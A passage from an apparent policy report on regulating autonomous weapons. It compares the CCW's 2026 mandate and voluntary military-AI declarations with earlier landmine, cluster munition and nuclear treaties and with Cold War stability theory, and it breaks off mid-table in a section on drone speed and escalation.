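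According to 日本時事新聞, the instrument should set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to autonomous weapons, and the measures to implement them. The group is to consider how existing law applies, what would help states implement it, and whether it needs codifying and developing. The last question leaves room for new rules, although the mandate no longer mentions prohibitions. The conference also endorsed the elements the group agreed in September, after the late cuts, so drafting starts from the weaker version.

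The group's report must make a recommendation on the text's legal status, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and its chair will brief the parties that November. The report is due at their 2028 meeting. The ten days of meetings should cost about $348,700, and the convention's small support unit will gain one full-time post.

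The group must also adopt its report by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028. If the group did recommend one, the parties would need consensus again to act on it. The Løvold account therefore treats these two steps as effectively a double veto. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post was more hopeful, saying a protocol "remains a possibility".

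Treaty supporters could have refused this, since the consensus rule gave each of them the same power to block it that Russia had. Stop Killer Robots had urged them to use that power, calling any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources". NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that negotiators thought the deal was better than nothing and proof that UN disarmament could still function.

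This is largely because treaty supporters had more to lose from a failure than Russia did. The old mandate ran out in 2026, so without a new one the expert group would have stopped meeting, and treaty supporters would have lost the only talks on these weapons in which all four major powers take part. Russia would have lost little, since it thinks existing law is enough. In a negotiation by consensus, a government that can accept failure has more bargaining power, however few governments agree with it.

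Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". Diplomats who treat consensus as an aspiration try hard to agree and then vote if they fail, but the CCW's parties stop without voting.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). But the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, said in the title of *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that "we must take the issue elsewhere". States have moved talks to other forums before, with mixed results.

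### What earlier weapons treaties achieved

| Text | Forum | Members | Major powers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | CCW, by consensus | 111 | All four |
| Landmines, 1997 | Separate conference | About 160 | None |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Separate conference | About 110 | None |
| Cluster munitions, 2011 draft | CCW, by consensus | Never adopted | None |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Conference called by the General Assembly | More than 70 | None |

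#### Blinding lasers

The protocol on blinding lasers is the best evidence that the CCW can produce a ban that includes the major powers. It forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and no army is known to have fielded them on any scale since the protocol was adopted.

The ban on blinding lasers was also easy to accept. It does not cover the lasers that armies use to measure distances and guide bombs, even if one accidentally blinds someone, and those were the lasers generals cared about. A few weeks before the parties met in September 1995, the Pentagon had announced its own policy against weapons designed to blind, so for the United States the protocol wrote an existing policy into law. Nothing comparable has happened with autonomous weapons, which several armies are buying in growing numbers.

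#### Landmines and cluster munitions

The landmine and cluster munition treaties both followed a disappointment in the CCW. In May 1996 the convention's parties tightened its protocol on mines but would not ban mines altogether. That October, Canada invited governments to conclude a total ban by the end of the following year. In November 2006 the parties declined to open negotiations on a cluster munitions treaty, and Norway immediately announced a conference of its own.

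Supporters negotiated the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions under rules that allowed a two-thirds majority to decide. An arms producer could take part and argue for exceptions, but it could not veto the text. At the final landmine talks in Oslo in 1997, the United States sought several changes, including an exception for the Korean peninsula. The attempt failed, and the United States did not sign. In the last days of the cluster munition talks in Dublin in 2008, Britain agreed to give up the two types it had hoped to keep.

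Article 21 of the cluster munitions convention also allows members to fight alongside non-members that use these weapons, so NATO states could join the treaty without leaving joint operations with the United States. Campaigners disliked the clause, but the treaty would probably have had fewer members without it.

There is some evidence that non-members changed their conduct, at least in peacetime. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, before the treaty, and has hardly used any since the 1991 Gulf War. Open trade in these mines almost disappeared. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, although some large wars ended in those years and clearance teams removed many older mines. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them,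 partly because the political climate had made it harder to get sales approved.

States outside the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions have not maintained their restraint in a major war. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022 and has used cluster munitions throughout the war. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions from July 2023 and approved a transfer of anti-personnel mines in November 2024. The norm seems to have discouraged the use of these weapons when armies had little need for them.

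#### The veto in reverse

In 2011 the United States asked the CCW for a protocol on cluster munitions that would be weaker than the 2008 treaty but cover the producers that had stayed out of it. The draft would have banned only munitions made before 1980 and let states keep using many newer ones. American officials argued that countries outside the treaty held 85 to 90 per cent of the world's stocks, so even a modest rule would take more weapons out of service than a strict one those countries ignored.

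On the last day, Costa Rica spoke for about fifty states that could not accept the draft. Most of them had joined or signed the 2008 treaty, and they feared that a second, looser law would make the newer munitions seem acceptable. The draft failed because it lacked consensus.

In 2011, small and middle states used the veto to block a draft agreement on cluster munitions that major powers wanted. It is hard to judge whether this saved lives. Some of the cluster munitions that Russia later fired in Ukraine came from Soviet stocks that the draft might have covered, if Russia had joined and obeyed. A government can use consensus to preserve whatever it already has. Costa Rica used it in 2011 to protect a stricter treaty, and Russia uses it today to keep its freedom of action.

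#### The nuclear ban

In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations on a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks. The following July, 122 states voted for the finished text, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined, and there is little sign that the treaty has changed any nuclear-armed government's arsenal or plans. Several of these governments have since enlarged their arsenals. One indirect effect is that some banks and pension funds cite the treaty when they refuse to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons.

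Support for a treaty can shrink between the vote and ratification. Only about 60 per cent of the 122 states that voted for the nuclear text have joined it, whereas the cluster munitions treaty, which 107 states adopted, has about that many members. If the 98 states counted in Geneva followed the nuclear pattern, a treaty on autonomous weapons would have about 60 members.

#### Consensus first, then a vote

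States have also combined consensus with majority voting. Governments negotiated the Arms Trade Treaty under a consensus rule, which let Iran, North Korea and Syria block it at the final conference in March 2013. Its sponsors took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China, India and Russia abstained, but China joined the treaty in 2020. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it, then announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

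This method would suit the calendar the CCW has just adopted. If the expert group produces a good text by 2028 and one or two governments block it, supporters could put the text to a vote in New York. The method worked in 2013 because the three objectors were isolated and the big arms exporters had already shaped the treaty to their liking. On autonomous weapons, the most likely objectors are the exporters themselves. They know a vote might follow, so they have a reason to weaken the text beforehand.

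A majority in the Assembly would not be hard to find, because 98 votes are more than half of its 193 members. Even if the Assembly required a two-thirds majority, it would not count abstentions, so 98 votes would carry a resolution unless 50 or more states voted no. Only five voted no in the First Committee in October.

### Voluntary declarations and the summits

Voluntary texts on military AI began in February 2023, when the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. At the summit, the United States proposed its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it reissued that November with the first group of endorsing states. South Korea hosted a second summit in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain a third in A Coruña in February 2026.

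| Text | Date | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague "call to action" | February 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| American-led declaration | November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Seoul "blueprint for action" | September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña declaration | February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The American-led declaration is the most specific of the four. A government that endorses it undertakes to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses of military AI, to train the people who use it, to test systems throughout their working lives and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It covers far more than weapons and prohibits nothing. Its endorsers include Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Austria also endorsed it and led one of its working groups while campaigning for a treaty, so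 at least one of the treaty's main advocates saw no conflict between the two.

The February 2023 draft included a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left it out. Russia, China and India have not endorsed the declaration.

The Hague text mostly invited governments to write national policies and keep talking. The fuller Seoul blueprint said that humans remain responsible for the effects of military AI, and it restored the commitment on nuclear weapons. In A Coruña, governments agreed to about twenty principles, including clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and the exchange of information on national oversight where security allowed. Canada, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed them.

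China dropped out in Seoul and the United States in A Coruña. The passage on nuclear weapons may have deterred China, although Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. China apparently preferred to say so directly to the United States rather than sign a text drafted by American allies. The American withdrawal followed the change of administration in 2025 and fits the new government's dislike of outside rules on AI. India endorsed neither the Hague text nor the Seoul one, and the organisers did not invite Russia to either meeting.

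The record since 2023 offers little evidence for the usual argument for voluntary texts, that they bring in states a treaty would deter. Of the four major powers, two endorsed the first and weakest text and none endorsed the latest. Fewer governments endorsed the A Coruña principles than either earlier summit text, and several of the most committed were NATO members or close partners that would have followed similar practices anyway.

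Voluntary declarations can still be useful. Armies that endorse the same testing standards can compare methods, and a smaller force can copy procedures it would not have designed alone. But nobody checks whether endorsing governments keep their promises, and the United States left the summit process without breaking any obligation.

### A strong treaty without major powers, or a weak text with them

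The Japanese government makes the best case for broad participation. In its 2024 submission to the UN, it called for "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones and said that every important state, including those with advanced technology, had to take part. 日本時事新聞 explains that if North Korea, Russia, China and the United States all stayed outside a protocol, Japan would have to obey it while its neighbours' weapons went unregulated. The newspaper finds this reasoning sensible but asks the government to say whether it still holds the position now that a text exists and the United States has openly proposed a non-binding one.

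A rough calculation helps to weigh this argument against the case for a strict treaty. Let *d* be the share of the harm from autonomous weapons that a set of rules would prevent wherever states obeyed it. Let *s* be the share of these weapons in the hands of states that join, and *k* the extent to which other states follow the rules without joining, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. If members comply, then

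share of harm prevented = d × (s + (1 − s)k)

The values below are invented to show how the trade-off behaves.

| Case | d | s | k | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak text that nearly every state joins | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0 | 9.5% |
| Strong treaty, members hold few of the weapons | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 | 4% |
| The same, with slight influence on non-members | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 11.6% |
| Strong treaty that some large producers join | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 24% |

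With these values, a strong treaty outperforms the weak text once its members hold about 12 per cent of the weapons, even if it influences nobody else. Kiribati and Costa Rica would not bring it near that level, but Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Türkiye or Ukraine might. Britain, France and Germany joined the landmine and cluster munition treaties but refused the nuclear ban. They gave up weapons they could replace and kept the one they thought they could not replace, so their decision on autonomous weapons will probably depend on which systems the first tier prohibits.

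The table may make the weak text look better than it is. If the expert group's instrument only restates humanitarian law, *d* could be close to zero, because most armies already claim to follow that law. But the calculation also leaves out the danger to a member whose enemy has not joined. That danger led Finland and its neighbours to leave the landmine treaty, and it would concern any European government considering a ban on weapons that Russia uses.

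States can sometimes have both a weaker set of rules that major powers accept and a stronger one that they reject. The mines protocol that the CCW's parties tightened in 1996 binds the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, none of which has joined the Ottawa treaty. It requires them to make anti-personnel mines detectable, and to fence and mark minefields or use mines that destroy themselves. About 160 other states accept the Ottawa treaty's complete ban. The two sets of rules have coexisted for almost thirty years, partly because the weaker one came first and nobody could present it as a retreat from the ban. In 2011 the CCW's parties failed to agree on a weaker protocol on cluster munitions, after many states had already adopted a treaty banning them in 2008.

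States could still start a separate process on autonomous weapons while the CCW talks continue. Before the November conference began, Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare one, according to Løvold. The new mandate does not prevent this, and there is a precedent for running both at once. The CCW went on discussing cluster munitions until 2011, three years after the Oslo process produced its treaty. Governments that joined a separate process would need to staff two sets of meetings, which is harder for the small delegations that most want a treaty. They would also have to decide whether taking part in the Geneva talks was still worth the concessions that consensus requires.

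## What stability means in nuclear arms control

The United States and Russia refuse a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, but from 1972 until February 2026 at least one treaty always limited their nuclear weapons or their defences against such weapons. They agreed to those limits as enemies, and for most of the Cold War without giving up many weapons. Both wanted stability, which meant arranging their forces so that neither had a reason to start a war or keep building weapons.

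### Schelling and Halperin's argument

Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that enemies can cooperate over their weapons, because some weapons increase the risk of a war that neither side wants. Until then, most Americans had thought of disarmament and defence as opposites, and anyone who claimed to share interests with the Soviet Union risked looking soft on communism. Jervis (1991) recounts in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* how the book challenged both assumptions.

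Schelling and other arms control theorists worried mainly that nuclear weapons might give "an enormous advantage" to whoever started a war. Suppose two governments both prefer peace, but each believes that war is close and that whoever fires first will do much better. Each may then attack simply because it expects the other to. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Defensive preparations can make this fear worse, because the other side sees them and concludes that it has little time left.

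Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, argued that enemies could act on this shared interest without trusting each other. He argued that what weapons could do mattered more than how many there were. Very accurate missiles endangered both sides because they could destroy an enemy's missiles on the ground. A missile that could hit only a city was useless for disarming an enemy but good for retaliation. Submarines that could hide and retaliate were welcome, but they were dangerous if they could approach a coast and fire without warning. He accepted some uncomfortable conclusions, including that weapons threatening civilians could be the safer kind and that an agreement might call for more weapons.

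Owning nuclear weapons was not enough to make a state safe, because a force that an enemy could destroy in one strike might invite the attack it was meant to deter. Wohlstetter (1959) called the nuclear balance "precarious" in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay that influenced Schelling.

### Two kinds of stability

Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Arms-race stability exists when neither side gains by building up faster than the other. Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, uses "strategic stability" to mean both together. James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2013), calls this the narrowest of the term's three meanings and complains that its users have never agreed on one. According to *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), the American and Soviet governments tied the term closely to the danger of a first strike when they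 first jointly adopted it in 1990.

Arms race stability and crisis stability can exist without each other. A treaty that froze missile numbers would stop a race in numbers, but a crisis would still be dangerous if a single raid could destroy the missiles. Two countries that kept all their missiles hidden at sea would have little reason to strike first, yet they might keep competing to build more for prestige.

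### Why warheads per missile mattered

A weapon's design can create a reason to attack. In one example, two sides each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying the silo it attacks, independently of the others.

Suppose two states each have 100 single-warhead missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it targets. An attacker that fires all 100 destroys 80 silos on average, which leaves it with no missiles against 20. If it fires 50, it destroys 40 on average and has 50 left against 60. However many it fires, the attacker on average uses up more missiles than it destroys, so both sides do better by waiting.

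With ten warheads per missile, 20 missiles carry 200 warheads, enough to aim two at each of the 100 silos. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. On average, the attack therefore destroys 96 silos and leaves the attacker with 80 missiles and the defender with 4.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles fired | Silos destroyed | Attacker's missiles left | Defender's missiles left |
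|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 96 | 80 | 4 |

A missile with *m* warheads, each aimed at a separate silo with a probability *p* of destroying it, destroys *mp* silos on average. An attacker destroys more silos than it uses missiles when *mp* is greater than 1. Two warheads per missile are enough if *p* is 0.8, but if *p* is 0.1, ten warheads destroy only one silo on average. The danger came from combining multiple warheads with accuracy, which American and Soviet engineers achieved during the 1970s and 1980s.

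In a crisis, each side in the ten-warhead case knows that if it waits, it may be left with 4 missiles. It also has a reason to launch as soon as its warning system reports an attack, so a false report could start a war. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

The same weapons encourage an arms race. Digging more silos is a poor defence, because the attacker can target each new one with two warheads, a fifth of a missile's load. The defender gets more from putting ten warheads on each of its own missiles, which makes the other side fear the same kind of attack.

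The example leaves out submarines, which a strike on silos cannot reach. The 4 surviving missiles alone would carry 40 warheads, enough to devastate 40 cities. Jervis argues that leaders who expect an all-out war to ruin both countries have almost no reason to strike first, whereas leaders who focus on counting surviving warheads have a strong one. Military planners did count them, so negotiators had to take those counts seriously.

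The first agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit these missiles, the interim agreement of 1972, was part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). It froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, and both sides went on adding warheads to each missile. SALT II, in 1979, limited a new type of land-based missile to ten warheads, but the United States never ratified it. The START treaty of 1991 halved the Soviet force of 308 heavy missiles, which carried ten warheads each. START II, in 1993, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it never took effect. The United States later cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each without a treaty, finishing in 2014.

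### Why a treaty limited defences

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 applied the same reasoning to missile defences, which can make a first strike more attractive. In the ten-warhead case, 100 interceptors could do little against an attack by 1,000 warheads, but they might stop most of the 40 that an enemy could still launch after being struck first.

The treaty banned nationwide missile defences, and a 1974 amendment limited each side to one site with up to 100 interceptors. Freedman writes in *Strategic Arms Control* that the treaty is widely considered the most important achievement of modern arms control because it addressed the original concern about crisis stability. The United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences against smaller missile forces such as North Korea's.

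The historian Francis Gavin is more sceptical. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), he points out that few American experts expected the Soviet defensive system, Galosh, to work, so the United States could have let its rival waste the money. After 1972 both countries also began a more expensive race to improve the quality of their weapons. The American ones included the MX and Trident D-5 missiles, whose accuracy suited them to attacking Soviet missiles. The treaties seem to have capped the weapons they covered and redirected some of the competition elsewhere.

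### What made the limits workable

Five conditions helped the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, agree on limits and keep to them. The table shows how these conditions applied to the ABM Treaty and to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces.

| Condition | ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | New START, 2011–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few parties | Two | Two |
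| Countable objects | Interceptors, their launchers and large radars | Warheads, missiles, launchers and bombers |
| Means of checking | Satellites, which each side promised not to obstruct | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections |
| Secure retaliation | Missiles on submarines | Missiles on submarines and mobile launchers |
| Shared fear | Nuclear war | Nuclear war |

New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Silos and submarines are large and take a long time to build, so each side can count the other's from satellite images. Those images do not show how many warheads a missile carries, so the treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base, and the host's crew would open its front section so the inspectors could count the warheads under their covers.

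Secure retaliation made cheating less frightening. If Russia had secretly built fifty extra missiles, American submarines could still have destroyed Russian cities, so the United States could have waited for proof before responding. In the earlier formula for what a rule is worth to a state, inspection raises *p*, the chance that rivals comply, and secure retaliation lowers *L*, the loss if they cheat. The shared fear of nuclear war raises *B*, the value of the other side's restraint.

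Schelling thought arms control could work without trust. He believed the two sides could reach a real understanding more easily if they admitted their distrust, and that some limits did not need a treaty. From 1958 to 1961 the Americans and Soviets stopped testing nuclear weapons without a formal agreement, each knowing that if it resumed, the other probably would too. Schelling expected informal limits to last longer if they were simple, such as a ban on all tests, than if they allowed tests of some sizes and banned others.

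The end of New START is a partial test of which conditions mattered most. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Both governments still said they would keep to the numerical limits, which suggests that satellites and self-interest can sustain a limit for a few years after inspections end. But confidence in the warhead count fell because neither side could look inside the other's missiles.

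### After New START expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. President Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits while Russia and the United States negotiated a replacement. President Trump declined, according to Daryl Kimball in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that included China. In September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

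Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They said they were committed to "strategic stability" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable. The United States, China and Russia, with Britain and France, have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

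China has less reason to accept limits. It has more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Trump said that when he asked China to stop building, it asked him in return to give up 2,000 weapons. China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the other two make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen did not repeat that demand, which may be a small opening for talks.

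A third nuclear power also makes stability harder to achieve. Suppose three countries each have 100 missiles with one warhead apiece. If two of them each fire 50 missiles at the third, they destroy 80 of its silos and have 100 missiles left between them to its 20. The third country could protect itself by building up to 200 missiles, but it could then do the same to either rival alone. Submarines reduce the problem, but no set of numbers reassures all three countries as well as equal numbers reassured two.

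### Doubts among strategists

Jervis accepts the logic of crisis stability but thinks it explains few wars. He found it hard to name one in which both sides, immediately after it began, would have preferred to return to the prewar peace. Governments usually fight over territory, power or ideology. The standard calculation compares striking first with striking second but leaves out how much a government values continued peace. A government content with its prospects may hold back even when striking first would give it an advantage, while one that expects its position to collapse may attack even if that advantage is slight.

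Stability could also conflict with other American goals. In July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, Schelling advised President Kennedy to plan for using a few nuclear weapons to show resolve if a war there went badly. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, thought the Soviets would answer with more weapons until somebody decided to launch everything. Gavin sees a contradiction between this advice and the book Schelling published the same year. The United States had promised to defend West Germany against stronger conventional forces, and only a threat to use nuclear weapons first could keep that promise credible. In Gavin's account, a political settlement over Germany in 1963 did more to calm relations than the balance of missiles.

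### Why non-nuclear states turned to a humanitarian argument

Countries without nuclear weapons have a more basic objection, that stability protects the arsenals of those that have them. Schelling acknowledged that measures against surprise attack "are designed to preserve a nuclear striking power". Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Stability gives those five a lasting reason not to disarm completely, because very small arsenals can look more dangerous than large ones. Ten hidden missiles would double a force of ten but hardly matter when each side has 1,000.

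The fall in the world's nuclear stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today is weak evidence that stability leads to disarmament. Most of the cuts came after the Cold War ended, and Jervis credits the progress of that period more to political change inside the Soviet Union than to clever weapons agreements.

The calculation also leaves out non-nuclear states. In the missile example, stability depends only on the weapons each side has left, not on the harm to people living downwind. Scientists have warned since the 1980s that smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and cause famine in countries that took no part in the war. Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested hydrogen bombs, has no say in whether any balance is stable.

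The humanitarian argument against nuclear weapons was attractive partly because any government, doctor or survivor could join a debate about burns, fallout and hunger. Debates about warheads and silos favour governments with secret intelligence and large defence ministries. Humanitarian arguments had already helped to produce the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, governments heard evidence that no state or relief organisation could cope with a nuclear explosion in a populated area. If nobody can manage the consequences, a low probability of war is not reassuring enough. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which a General Assembly majority had voted to negotiate, followed from that reasoning.

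The ban treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Its members adopted a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" and called nuclear weapons a threat to the security of every state, according to Jiji Press in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They thus disputed the claim that these weapons keep the peace, as well as describing the harm they do. They also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but postponed a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News in *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

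The nuclear powers usually argue that deterrence has prevented a war between them since 1945. Nobody can rerun those decades without the bomb, so we cannot tell from the record how much of the peace was due to deterrence and how much to luck. Schelling, more modestly, called stable deterrence "a poor second best" to a peaceful, disarmed world, and defended it because he doubted that governments could reach such a world or keep it disarmed.

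## How far the idea of stability fits military AI

Most of the conditions that let the United States and the Soviet Union limit their nuclear missiles are missing for autonomous weapons. The danger that fear and haste could push two governments into a war neither wants applies much more closely, because machines can react faster than people can think. The table compares the two kinds of weapon on five conditions, including dual use, meaning that civilians use the same technology.

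| Condition | Long-range nuclear missiles | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Countability | Hundreds of large missiles and bombers | Possibly millions of small drones |
| Verification | Satellites and inspections | No agreed method |
| Number of actors | Two in each main treaty | Dozens of states, and armed groups |
| Dual use | Warheads have no civilian use | Cameras, chips and software are commercial |
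| Secure retaliation | Missiles on submarines | Nothing comparable |

### Counting, dual use and the number of actors

New START covered only hundreds of missiles and bombers on each side, but Ukraine alone reported making more than two million drones in 2024. A drone that needs a person's approval for each strike looks the same as one that does not. Negotiators would also have to agree on what to count. The expert group's definition seems to cover even a Patriot battery, so a cap on autonomous weapons that used it would include systems their owners regard as ordinary air defence.

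The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, criticises both the American and the Chinese AI policy statements of July 2025 for treating AI as a class of weapons suited to "count-and-cap" verification. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability in which countries compete for industrial inputs. This is a strong objection to a cap on all military AI, but a weaker one to rules on particular weapons. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, sets no numerical limits. Inspectors can enforce a cap only if they know the total, but a single prohibited weapon proves a violation of a complete ban.

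The supply of AI weapons is hard to control because their components and software also have civilian uses. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few plants can make, so inspectors can concentrate on those plants. Small autonomous weapons have no equivalent bottleneck. Russia's V2U drone reportedly uses a commercial processor, and software that helps a camera drone follow a cyclist could help an armed drone follow a truck.

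The number of actors matters because of how states enforce arms control. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers could make claims that others can check, notes that states generally rely on reciprocity because no outside authority compels them to comply. If Russia had broken New START, the United States could have added warheads aimed at Russia. In a treaty with thirty members, which form 435 pairs of potential rivals instead of one, a state that resumed building autonomous weapons to punish one cheat would also alarm the other 28. Reciprocity does not work against drug gangs, which never accepted the limit.

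### Why a software update defeats inspection

Suppose a drone carries a camera, a radio, an explosive charge and a small computer that recognises vehicles. The computer marks a vehicle, sends the picture to an operator and attacks only after the operator approves. An engineer then changes the software so that the computer attacks the marked vehicle if the radio link has been dead for three seconds. The drone is now an autonomous weapon whenever the enemy jams its radio. Its hardware has not changed, and its owner could send the update to thousands of drones overnight and reverse it before inspectors arrived.

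Nuclear inspectors had physical evidence. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, but one banned Soviet missile closely resembled a permitted one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how experts built a detector that told missile types apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Trained people on either side could check the measurement against an objective standard. The paper argues that no comparable method exists for AI, because researchers cannot yet interpret neural networks well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

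Better interpretation of neural networks would not solve the problem in the drone example, because the step that asks for approval is ordinary code that any programmer can read. Inspectors need to know whether the code they read during a visit is the code the weapon will run in a war.

The same gap affects the Pentagon's rules. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) finds two ideas of control in the Pentagon's directive. The first is control by design, which means building a weapon so that commanders can exercise judgment. The second is control as a "finger on the button", which means that a weapon finishes its attack in the intended time or else stops or asks for more instructions. A review before deployment can check both, but a later update can remove either. The Geneva expert group dropped its proposal for a new legal review after major changes to a weapon.

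Governments could exchange test records to show how a weapon behaved in realistic trials. Allies already have reasons to do this. Between enemies, the records would cover only the version the army chose to test, and they might reveal how to fool it. For example, if they showed that a recognition system fails to detect trucks under netting, the other side would cover its trucks with netting.

Logs would be more useful. A weapon could record what its sensors detected, what the operator ordered and when. If the army immediately published a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code that changes when anyone edits the file, investigators could detect any later edits. After a strike on a bus, the log could show whether a person had approved it. But the army would hold the log and could refuse to release it. A Harpy destroys itself in the strike, so it would have to transmit its log first. Jamming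 could block that transmission, and autonomy is most valuable when the enemy is jamming.

The third kind of proposal limits hardware. Designers could add an arming circuit that works only after it receives a code from a control station, much as coded locks protect American nuclear weapons. A software update to the drone could not bypass the circuit, and an inspector could examine it. However, jamming could block the code and leave the drone useless, so an army at war would have a strong reason to remove the circuit. A government could also program the control station to send the code automatically.

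Controls on computer chips suit agreements on the largest AI models better than agreements on weapons such as drones, because a drone needs only one modest chip. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied AI development that depends on thousands of highly specialised chips. He concluded that, with enough preparation, verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons. The preparation includes ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an initial inspection system that governments could expand quickly.

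None of these measures would give a state such as Finland much assurance about what its neighbour's drones would do in wartime. They could still help settle disputes after an attack, or let a government show that it is complying.

### Secure retaliation

The nuclear powers' ability to retaliate would still protect them under a treaty on autonomous weapons, because a secret drone programme would not in itself remove that ability. Ukraine has no such protection, and Finland depends on its allies for it. Cheating would therefore be less dangerous to the United States and Russia than to most of the states asking them to accept a treaty, which is another reason to doubt that fear of cheating explains why the two powers refuse.

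AI could, however, weaken secure retaliation itself. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND, an American research organisation, thought faster analysis of growing amounts of sensor data could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable. Suppose a country hides 100 missile launchers on trucks. If its rival can find 20, 80 survive a first strike, but if the rival can find 95, only 5 do. The country cannot see how well the rival's software works, so it may prepare for the worse case by building more missiles or planning to launch sooner.

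Here the nuclear idea of stability applies with little adjustment. More missiles would weaken arms-race stability, and a plan to launch sooner would weaken crisis stability. The danger depends on what a government believes the search software can do, so it could arise even if the software worked badly. Submarines would reduce the danger, since they are harder to find than trucks.

### Speed, swarms and escalation

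The idea of crisis stability applies most directly to the speed of autonomous weapons. Drones flying at 50 metres a second and detected 1 kilometre away arrive in 20 seconds. An operator who needs 5 seconds for each decision can deal with 4 of them, so if 20 arrive together, 16 get through. In general, one operator can handle D ÷ (v × t) drones, where D is the detection distance, v the drones' speed and t the time per decision.

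| Situation | Drones the defender can handle |
|---|---|
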